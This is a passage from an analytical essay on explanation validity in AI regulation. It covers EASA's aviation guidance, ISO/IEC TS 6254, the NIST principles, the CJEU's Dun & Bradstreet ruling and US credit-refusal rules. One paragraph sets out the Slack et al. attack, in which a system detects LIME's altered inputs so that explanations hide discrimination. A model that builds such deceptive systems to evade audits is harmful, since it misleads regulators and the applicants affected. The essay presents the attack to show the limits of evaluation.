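EASA proposes five attributes for assessing operational explanations: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It describes anticipated means of compliance for the first four. It addresses validity only in objective EXP-17, where it tells the applicant in a single sentence to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each relevant output. The objective does not define validity or describe what evidence would establish it.

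Three explanations of the diversion show why this matters:

- "Eastfield has the better wind." This is false, because Eastfield's wind penalty is twice Northport's.
- "Eastfield is open and you have enough fuel to reach it." This may well be true, but if it is equally true of Northport it does not explain the choice.
- "Northport is better on time and wind, but rebooking passengers there would cost much more." This gives the actual reason.

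EXP-17 should rule out the first explanation. An applicant could argue that the second is valid because everything in it is correct. EXP-17, like IEEE's honesty condition, rules out false explanations but doesn't give a way to detect them.

Engineers can partly test the explanation by changing the inputs and checking whether the assistant's choice changes. If wind were the reason for choosing Eastfield, making the wind equal at both airports should remove Eastfield's advantage. With a wind penalty of 5 at each, Eastfield's total falls to 40 and the assistant still proposes it. With the original wind penalties, raising Eastfield's rebooking cost from 5 to 11 brings its total to 51, and the assistant switches to Northport. Engineers could run the same trials on a neural network in a simulator without understanding its parameters. These trials would test the explanation's fidelity but not its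 faithfulness.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026), from a British project, proposes a different approach for AI agents that control simulated air traffic. The agents display their plans so that human experts can assess them the way they assess trainee controllers, and the project treats these assessments as the natural source of validity under EXP-17. Experts can tell whether a plan is safe and efficient, but their approval cannot establish faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. The simulator's logs could provide a better check because they would show whether an agent later followed its plan.

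### What certification experts say

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI explanation and certification between January and March 2024. One question was whether explainability was measurable enough to assess in a certification process. Almost all the experts said that it is not truly measurable and will not become so, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. One doubted that user studies would help much, because users differ so widely.

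All the interviewees lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and Fresz and colleagues found them through their professional networks. The interviews were not specifically about aviation, but the experts' answers suggest that EASA did not overlook an established test when it left EXP-17 without a means of compliance.

The experts disagreed about how much explanation methods could contribute to certification. Eight expected a medium impact, three a low one, three an impact between low and medium, and one "medium/high". The sceptics thought performance thresholds would matter more, or that the methods could never be robust enough for complex systems. Those who had used the methods successfully pointed to errors they had found, such as faults in an image model and bias in a text application. They saw explanations as one small piece of evidence, alongside testing and human inspectors.

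Two of the experts raised a problem relevant to EXP-17. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. Fresz and colleagues point out that even an honest manufacturer's explanations may be wrong, because the method that generates them may be wrong. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with present methods, or certifiers would have to examine how the explanations were produced, which would require them to know much more about AI.

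Time series are another difficulty. One expert's project had produced useful explanations for images but not for time series, and another expert had tested methods that missed frequency patterns in such data. Aviation has many time series, including radar tracks and flight recordings, and a method that works on camera images may not work on them.

The interviews support EASA's attention to how detailed explanations are and when they are given. Several experts complained that researchers tend to assume people always want a complete explanation, but that professionals such as doctors usually want one only in particular cases and have little time to read it.

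### Safeguards that don't rely on the explanation

EASA treats explanations as one safeguard, but its main one is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Engineers traditionally trace software back to written requirements, but a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data. Learning assurance therefore also covers whether the data are correct and representative, and whether the model performs well on cases that were not in its training data.

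Cima and colleagues describe the steps as a W-shaped process, an extension of the V-shaped one that engineers use for conventional systems. The applicant prepares the data, trains a model and evaluates it on separate test data. After moving the model to the hardware that will run it in service, the applicant verifies it again, because the transfer can change its performance. Finally, the applicant checks that the data were used correctly throughout.

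EASA considers explanations impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. A clear explanation of an unreliable recommendation is of little use to a pilot. But the agency acknowledges that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inner design of a neural network, so explanations and learning assurance cannot replace each other.

During the flight, the system must also be able to indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04). It must monitor whether its inputs lie within its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the applicant has established its performance (EXP-05). If the wind at Eastfield exceeded that range, the diversion assistant should detect this, and the captain should have a procedure for responding (EXP-18).

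These safeguards can protect a flight even when an explanation is wrong or missing, but they do not show that it is correct. The assistant could be 95% confident in Eastfield, with every input well within range, and still wrongly tell the captain that the wind was the reason.

EASA also limits where applicants may use machine learning. It will initially refuse machine-learning components at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft, A and B, which apply where failures would be most serious. For unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. If a model's inner workings remain too opaque to meet all the objectives, applicants may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

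The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for uses such as aircraft systems and air traffic control if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. It also wants humans to keep sole authority over decisions, which would leave little room for Level 2 and none for Level 3.

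### The 2025 rule proposal and Proposed Issue 3

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The agency confirmed to Halldale that it would still classify systems by their authority and use safety impact as an additional criterion. A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

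According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone website 120magl, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It places operational explainability under a requirement for human-centred design. EASA also told Halldale that certified systems are not allowed to keep learning in operation. This makes explanations easier to check, because the model in service stays the same as the one engineers tested until someone approves an update.

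EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA also lists a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without dealing directly with an end user or contributing to a decision.

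The draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters. The draft also brings large language models into scope and adds two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. The content of that alert is crucial because it may be all the person has to go on. Under delegated oversight, a separate system takes over the supervisor's role. No pilot or controller then reads an explanation during the flight, so safety depends more on what engineers and certifiers established beforehand.

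EASA's short summaries of the two drafts do not mention a means of compliance for validity, though the full texts may be more detailed. EASA's September paper suggests questions that authorities could put to applicants. One is about how the applicant has addressed explanations, alerts, override and training, but none is about how the applicant knows that the explanations are true.

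## Explanation properties in ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the NIST principles

EASA requires valid explanations but does not define validity. ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the NIST principles define more precisely what an explanation is. NIST makes accuracy a separate requirement, while under the ISO/IEC definitions a statement can count as an explanation even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. Unlike IEEE 7001, neither document grades systems from low to high.

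### Describing what an audience needs

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, is a guide to choosing explanation methods. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs, but the definitions, opening clauses and table of contents are free. A team that follows the guide first works out who needs an explanation and why, then describes that need with a list of properties and looks for a method that can meet it.

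The properties include the audience's expertise, the scope of the information, completeness, depth and the reasoning path. A lender planning its refusal letters could use them to consider whether the reader understands scoring formulas and whether the letter should cover one refusal or the lender's whole policy. It could also consider which factors the letter can leave out and how much of the arithmetic to show.

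These properties describe a need, so more of each is not automatically better. An applicant may need a shallow explanation where an auditor needs a deep one. ISO/IEC TS 6254 formally defines 30 terms, but not "depth" or "completeness". ISO/IEC refer readers to one annex, "Extent of explainability and interaction with related concepts", for the document's exact technical scope, although its title suggests a scale. All three annexes in the published edition are "informative", which in ISO usage means they contain no requirements.

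Another of these annexes covers concerns and limitations. Its headings in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft included over-interpretation, information overload and "excessive persuasion", the risk that an explanation convinces people too well.

### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC specify that the "reasons" in their definition of explainability are "rationales or justifications". An explanation expresses either one in a way that people can understand.

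A rationale is information on which decisions are made. A rationale for a particular decision identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision over the other possible outcomes. It identifies causes relevant to the decision, but "without assumption on the set of causes" that actually affected the process. ISO/IEC kept the wording of both definitions from the March draft.

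In the loan example, "The missed payment took off 4 points and your postcode took off 2" is a rationale, but the letter about employment is not, because its 6-point deduction is invented. The lender could instead write, "You have been in your job for only seven months, and careful lenders look for a full year." The lender would then no longer be claiming that the formula used length of employment. If careful lenders do follow this rule, short employment would be a sufficient ground for refusal, and one the applicant could understand. On this reading, the rewritten letter would be a justification, and therefore an explanation, even though most applicants would still take it for the reason they were refused.

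A strict reader could object that the letter is not a justification. ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines a cause as a circumstance that can lead to a given decision, and this lender's formula cannot refuse anyone for short employment, so short employment is not a cause.

But an unfaithful explanation can satisfy the strict reading too. Imagine a second lender whose program applies two rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

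1. Refuse anyone with a flagged postcode.
2. Refuse anyone with three missed payments.

An applicant has both a flagged postcode and three missed payments. The program refuses at rule 1 because of the postcode and never counts the payments. The lender writes: "You have missed three payments, and we refuse anyone who has." This statement is true, gives a sufficient reason for refusal, and names a cause that can lead this program to refuse. It is a justification on any reading, but the applicant can't tell from the letter that the postcode decided the case.

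There is a good argument for allowing justifications. ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes that people who use an AI system often want to justify their own actions to others, such as a doctor telling a patient that they have a serious illness. The patient mainly wants to know whether the diagnosis is right. Pointing to features of the scan that are sufficient for the diagnosis helps to answer that, even if the network relied on different ones.

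However, ISO/IEC also list "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the aims of explainability. A justification cannot serve this aim, because the reasons it gives need not be the ones the system used. A regulator or customer who wants to know the system's reasons would have to ask specifically for rationales.

### Behavioural accuracy

ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses the word "faithfulness" but does not define it. The nearest term it defines is "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Other researchers call this fidelity.

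To check it, an evaluator follows the explanation as if it were the rule and compares the results. The original letter about employment implies a rule of 3 points per income band, minus 6 for anyone with less than a year in the job. With the approval threshold still at 5, the rule gives these results for the refused applicant and three others:

| Applicant | Income band | Missed payments | Flagged postcode | Under a year in job | Lender's formula | Letter's rule |
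|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 3: refuse | 3: refuse |
| B | 3 | 0 | No | No | 9: approve | 9: approve |
| C | 2 | 0 | No | No | 6: approve | 6: approve |
| D | 4 | 2 | Yes | No | 2: refuse | 12: approve |

The invented rule matches three of the four decisions, a behavioural accuracy of 75%. If the evaluator compares only the decision for the applicant who received the letter, the accuracy is 100%. The definition does not specify which decisions to compare or how close a match is enough.

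Testing more applicants would show that this letter's rule is false, but it would not expose the analyst's short-employment formula, which matched every applicant on file. ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines simulatability as people's ability to apply the given criteria mentally and obtain the output. Simulatability is no better at exposing false explanations, because an applicant could easily apply the letter's false rule in their head.

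### The four NIST principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, separate the existence of an explanation from its quality. They propose four principles for systems that are meant or required to be explainable:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes |
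| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough |

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system can meet it with an explanation that is wrong, uninformative or impossible to understand. Whether an explanation meets the second depends on the audience and the purpose, and Phillips and colleagues expect this to change as people gain experience with a system. The letter about employment satisfies both principles but fails the third, which Phillips and colleagues added because the first two do not require an explanation to be true.

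NIST's example for the fourth principle is a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. Given a blurred picture of a bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. A lender could have its system refer an unusual application to a person, with a note that its training data contained no similar cases.

Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. Suppose the refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The refusal was a mistake, but a letter with the full calculation would still explain it accurately. The letter about employment would give the wrong reason even if the applicant would have defaulted and the refusal was right. An ISO/IEC justification can blur this distinction because it gives evidence that a decision is correct without showing how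 the system reached it.

The third principle's wording leaves a gap. An explanation can reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process, and the report defines process broadly enough to include documentation and information about the data. A lender that truthfully described its data and workflow could argue that its explanation was accurate, even if it never told an applicant why the system had refused them.

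### Measuring the principles

Phillips and colleagues describe measures of decision accuracy as established and measures of explanation accuracy as still under development. For the meaningful principle, they review experiments in which people predict a model's output, use explanations to complete a task, or rate the explanations they have read. For explanation accuracy, they review methods that include deleting the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. They do not discuss how to evaluate knowledge limits because they knew of little work on it.

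A common way to measure explanation accuracy is to score how well the explanation predicts the system's outputs, which again measures behavioural accuracy. Phillips and colleagues accept elsewhere in their report that an explanation can mimic a system's predictions and still mislead people, so a good score on this measure is not enough.

An attack by Slack and others exploits the difference. To explain a single case, LIME sends the black box many slightly altered copies of it. The copies do not look quite like real data, so a dishonest developer can build a system that detects them. In the loan example, the system would penalise flagged postcodes for real applicants but ignore postcodes for altered copies. LIME would fit its explanation to the outputs for the copies and report that postcode hardly mattered. The explanation would also score well if an evaluator tested it on more altered copies.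 It would score worse on real applicants if enough of them were close enough to the threshold for the postcode to change the decision.

Phillips and colleagues also apply the principles to people and find that people do poorly. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People are also inaccurate when they report which facial features they used to recognise someone. A loan officer's explanation of a refusal might therefore be no more accurate than a machine's. But investigators can rerun a saved model with one input changed, and they cannot rerun the loan officer's original decision that way.

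### Short explanations and accurate ones

Accuracy can conflict with the meaningful principle. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which people understand at once. On some measures it would score low for accuracy because it omits why forecasters issued the warning. A full account would be more accurate but less useful to someone who needs to find shelter, so Phillips and colleagues leave room for different accuracy measures. This flexibility is sensible, but it allows a single score to combine incompleteness, as in the tornado warning, with falsehood, as in the letter about employment.

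In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to derive how much accuracy a short explanation must lose. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. An explanation counts as interpretable if its complexity is below a limit k, which represents what a person can grasp.

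The central theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the system. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would not need a longer program. An explanation much simpler than the system must therefore be wrong on at least one input, which is a formal version of Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes.

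Rao concludes from this that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error. Regulators therefore have to limit the complexity of the systems they allow, accept some error up to a limit set for each use, or give up on explanations that people can understand. Rao recommends stricter error limits for riskier uses, as long as explanations within those limits exist.

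### How far the limits reach

The central theorem is sound but weak, because it guarantees only that an explanation much simpler than the system will be wrong for at least one input. Suppose a lender applies a formula to all but a thousand of a million possible applicant profiles, and hard-codes arbitrary decisions for those thousand. A full description of the system must list the exceptions, so the formula alone is a much simpler explanation, and it is still right for 99.9% of the profiles.

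Rao's trade-off depends on worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. If approval and refusal are 1 apart, the formula's worst-case error is 1, the same as for an explanation that is wrong half the time. Its average error over the profiles is 0.001, which many regulators might well call negligible. Rao also argues that the error becomes non-negligible as systems grow more complex, but the bound behind this argument depends only on the distance between possible outputs, so it does not grow with complexity. If the output is a finely graded score, the bound can be almost zero.

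Kolmogorov complexity is also an imperfect measure of how easily people can understand a system, because a short program can behave in ways that nobody can follow, while a long list of simple cases may be easy to read. No general procedure can compute it, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to it. A neural network with millions of parameters could give exactly the same answers as the lender's three-term formula, in which case its complexity would be no greater than the formula's.

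Explanation can become harder as the number of inputs grows. For functions whose output changes gradually, Rao considers an explanation that divides each input into intervals and gives one output for every combination of intervals. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 entries and ten inputs need 10 billion. A linear formula with ten inputs fits on one line, so this growth cannot be unavoidable for every such function, although Rao presents it as unavoidable. Rao also shows that the growth is much slower when real data vary in only a few independent ways. If data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the number of entries is about 10 instead of 1,000.

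Explanations of single cases mostly avoid this difficulty. Rao proves that, within a small enough neighbourhood of one case, a single constant describes a gradually changing system to any desired accuracy. For the lender, such an explanation would be "Applicants almost identical to you get almost the same score." It is short and predicts the outputs well, but it gives no reason for the score. Rao's measure of error, like behavioural accuracy, depends only on the outputs.

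More useful statements about single cases can also be exact. "With no missed payment, we would have approved you" is either true or false, and the lender can check by running the model once, however complex the model is. Such a statement is readable and may contain no error, because it doesn't approximate the whole model. The trade-off between readability and accuracy applies to explanations that approximate a system across all its inputs, which refusal letters rarely do.

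Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself by requiring a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output while staying accurate. But the accuracy required there is that of the system's decisions, while the theorems concern errors in explanations. A system can stay fully accurate even if its explanation is approximate. Rao leaves tests on real models to future work, so the trade-off is best understood as a warning to regulators who demand a simple and perfect substitute for a complex system.

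### Adoption, and what a pass mark would need

National standards bodies are adopting TS 6254 unchanged. Danish Standards published it as *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025) in the same month as the original, and INCITS (2026), a US standards body, has also adopted it. The document offers guidance rather than a test. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on which of them suit which objectives, and its definition of behavioural accuracy sets no minimum. The NIST principles set no minimum for explanation accuracy either, and Phillips and colleagues doubt that any single measure will suit every case.

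Rao's analysis is more useful as a guide to what a regulator would have to decide than as a proof of impossibility. A workable requirement would specify the acceptable kind of explanation, the inputs it must cover, the largest tolerable error and a limit on complexity. A developer could otherwise submit the whole model as its own explanation if complexity were unlimited, or pass with the letter about employment if no maximum error were set. Even with all four, the requirement would test only fidelity, so a regulator that wanted rationales would also need evidence about the system's decision process.

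Agreement on such numbers was still distant in 2023. Nannini and colleagues reviewed policy documents that year and found that policies often relied on coarse ideas of explanation, partly because there was no consensus on what makes an explanation of an algorithm valid. Evaluation methods may develop elsewhere in the ISO/IEC programme. A draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems, DTS 42119-3, covers benchmarks and calibration errors, and lists TS 6254 as a related document on explanation methods.

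## The right to an explanation in Dun and Bradstreet Austria

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a justification can count as an explanation without giving the system's own reasons. Some people in the EU have a legal right to more than that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out what they can demand. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Unlike the IEEE, EASA and NIST documents, this interpretation is binding law.

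### A ten-euro phone contract

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. The company had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

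That decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided the company had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in the Administrative Court in Vienna, which referred the dispute to the CJEU in 2022.

The Vienna court suspected that the company's information was false as well as vague. According to it, CK had very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court therefore asked, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can check whether it is accurate, that is, whether the decision was really based on it.

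The Vienna court had also appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK verify this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

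In the loan example, if the lender disclosed the invented rule about short employment as its formula, the refused applicant could redo the calculation and find nothing wrong. A list of other applicants' data and scores could expose the false formula, because the invented rule gets some of those scores wrong.

### What the Court required

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the CJEU had already held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if another company draws strongly on the score. The duty to explain can therefore fall on a company that only supplies scores.

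The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents in other languages suggest that the information should be useful, relevant, important or easy to understand. It treated these meanings as complementary. The Court then reasoned that the information is mainly meant to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. People can't fully use these rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

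The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from this duty. Handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

The Court suggested a simpler approach for credit profiles. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term.

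Of the four explanations of the refused loan, "An automated system made the decision" is clearly too shallow to meet this requirement. "The missed payment counted against you" is also inadequate because it doesn't reveal that the lender used the postcode. The full formula, with the applicant's values filled in, might be acceptable because it has only three terms and most people could follow it with a little help, but a printout of a neural network's parameters would not be. Telling the applicant which changes would have led to approval comes closest to what the Court suggested.

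The Court did not specify which changes a company has to report, or how many. If a decision depends on three factors, a lender can list them all. If it depends on several hundred, thousands of combinations of changes might turn a refusal into an approval, and a concise letter can include only a few. The company chooses which to include, and may prefer those that cause it the least trouble.

### Whether "actually applied" requires faithfulness

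The words "actually applied" rule out the letter about employment, because its reason was invented. They also seem to rule out some justifications that would satisfy ISO/IEC, such as the second lender's letter about three missed payments, which cited a rule that the lender's program never reached.

The letter that mentioned income and the missed payment but omitted the postcode is a closer case. Everything in it was true, but the applicant could not learn which personal data the lender had used, so the letter should fail too. The ruling is clearer on this point than IEEE's honesty condition.

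The CJEU also dealt with the mismatch in CK's case. If the company had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand that profile under her right of access to her data. If the actual result differed from the one it had told her, the company would also have to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. Explaining some other calculation, such as one with equal weighting, would not be enough.

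All this supports reading the ruling as a faithfulness requirement, but the ruling provides no test of faithfulness. The Vienna court had asked directly whether people must be able to check that an explanation is accurate. The CJEU answered this question together with two others, describing what the explanation must contain but not saying whether the person must be able to verify it. The CJEU did say that people can check whether their personal data are correct, but under a different part of Article 15. An applicant can use that right to find a payment wrongly recorded as late, but not to find out whether late payments determined the decision about them.

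The Court's suggestion about changed data also does not fit easily with "actually applied". A company can rerun its model to find out how changed data would affect the result, so its statement would have fidelity but need not reveal any procedure or principle. This hardly matters for a readable formula, because the company can provide both the statement and the procedure. For a neural network, a reliable counterfactual may be the best explanation available, and a court that accepted it as sufficient would in practice require fidelity.

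A company could also give a faithful explanation by keeping it general. The lender might write, "We trained a model on past customers' repayments, and it used your income, payment history and postcode." This is true and names the data, but it doesn't explain why the lender rejected this applicant. The Court's emphasis on understanding the reasons for a decision suggests that such a letter would be insufficient, though national courts will have to decide how specific an explanation must be.

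### Who could check, and trade secrets

An applicant has little information to check an explanation against. CK could see that a very good rating did not fit a refusal, but she would have had no such clue if the explanation had been false but consistent with the refusal. The expert's list would have helped, but the CJEU neither adopted nor rejected it as a minimum for disclosure. The CJEU objected to formulas only when sent on their own, so a national court could perhaps still order a company to disclose one along with an intelligible explanation.

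Data protection authorities are better placed to check an explanation, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. An authority with access to the model could rerun the refused application with an unflagged postcode and find that a letter giving the missed payment as the only reason was incomplete.

Companies may object that such information is a trade secret or contains other people's personal data. The CJEU ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court, which then balances the rights on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may let the company withhold its exact weights from an applicant, but it must decide case by case. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever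 it would compromise a trade secret.

This procedure gives the evidence to an authority or court that could test the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether that body should also verify that the company's information was accurate. The CJEU's answer mentions only the weighing of rights, so an authority could decide what an applicant may see without comparing the explanation with the model. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the ruling does not specify when and how companies should consult the authorities, and that the procedure could burden regulators.

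### Strong and sceptical readings

Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, sets out the main positions. Sceptics argued that Articles 13 and 14 concern only a system's general logic and that Article 22 gives a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding introduction. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the sceptics had misframed the issue, because the rights taken together required explanations in practice.

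The ruling favours Selbst and Powles. The CJEU used recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, and its interpretation covered the result of a decision as well as the general mechanism. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, still describes scholars as divided between a limited "right to be informed" and a full right to explanation, but the limited reading is harder to defend now that the court has expressly recognised a right to an explanation. The paper also notes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive uses similar language, which makes the GDPR an important guide to interpreting it. If so, the ruling could affect what lenders have to explain under both laws.

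Companies must make clear which data they used, but the Court said that a complex formula on its own would not suffice, and it cited guidelines under which companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) may therefore go too far in summarising the judgment as requiring detailed information on data and formulas. A company that followed this summary literally could still break the law.

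The more serious objection is that even an accurate account of which factors mattered is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits this objection to Edwards and Veale (2017). The CJEU partly answers it by judging information on whether it helps people contest a decision. But an applicant who learns that their postcode lowered their score by 2 points can do little with that unless a law restricts the use of postcodes or a human reviewer is willing to disregard them.

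### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since added a second right to an explanation, in Article 86 of the AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken".

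The right under Article 86 covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. One of these uses is assessing individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, notes. Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer made the final decision after reading the lender's score, the applicant might have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) but could still have one under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

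Article 86 requires less depth in one respect, because a lender could explain that the score was the main element in a loan officer's decision, leave the score itself unexplained, and argue that it had described the system's role. The article also omits the words "actually applied", though a court could still decide that a false explanation is not meaningful.

It is also unclear when the right begins. Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but it does not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

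On a literal reading, people have therefore had this right since August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not yet apply. A lender could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

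The amended Act generally applies to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that installed its scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might therefore avoid Article 86 for as long as it used that system. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

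US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines what this duty demands. One purpose of the duty is to discourage discrimination, so the reasons have to be faithful. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race, and report a harmless reason.

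Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. The letter about employment would break the first condition, and the letter about the missed payment would break the second if the postcode was also a principal reason.

The required depth of explanation is modest. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a list such as "Missed payments; location of residence" could be enough. An applicant who received only this list would not know how the factors were weighted, what the threshold was, or what would have led to approval.

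No single method for choosing the principal reasons is compulsory. The official interpretation gives two examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose that the averages for the loan example are these:

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average just above the threshold | Average for all applicants |
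|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Missed payments | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Postcode | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant is 3 points below average on missed payments and 1.5 below on postcode, so missed payments are the largest factor. Compared with all applicants, the gap on missed payments shrinks to 1 point and postcode becomes the largest factor. The formula and the applicant are the same in both cases, and both methods are acceptable. A lender that reported only the largest factor could therefore choose whether to mention the postcode by choosing the comparison group, unless the postcode counted as a principal reason in its own right. With a complex model, the lender also needs an attribution method to divide the score among the factors, and these methods can disagree too.

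The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars of federal guidance on complex models on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, issued in 2022, the bureau told lenders that they could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it added that lenders should not pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it was not the real one.

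The withdrawals did not remove the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column from July 2026, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that repeats the duty for machine-learning models. The description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the number may be a mistake, and the column alone is weak evidence that the bureau has reinstated its guidance.

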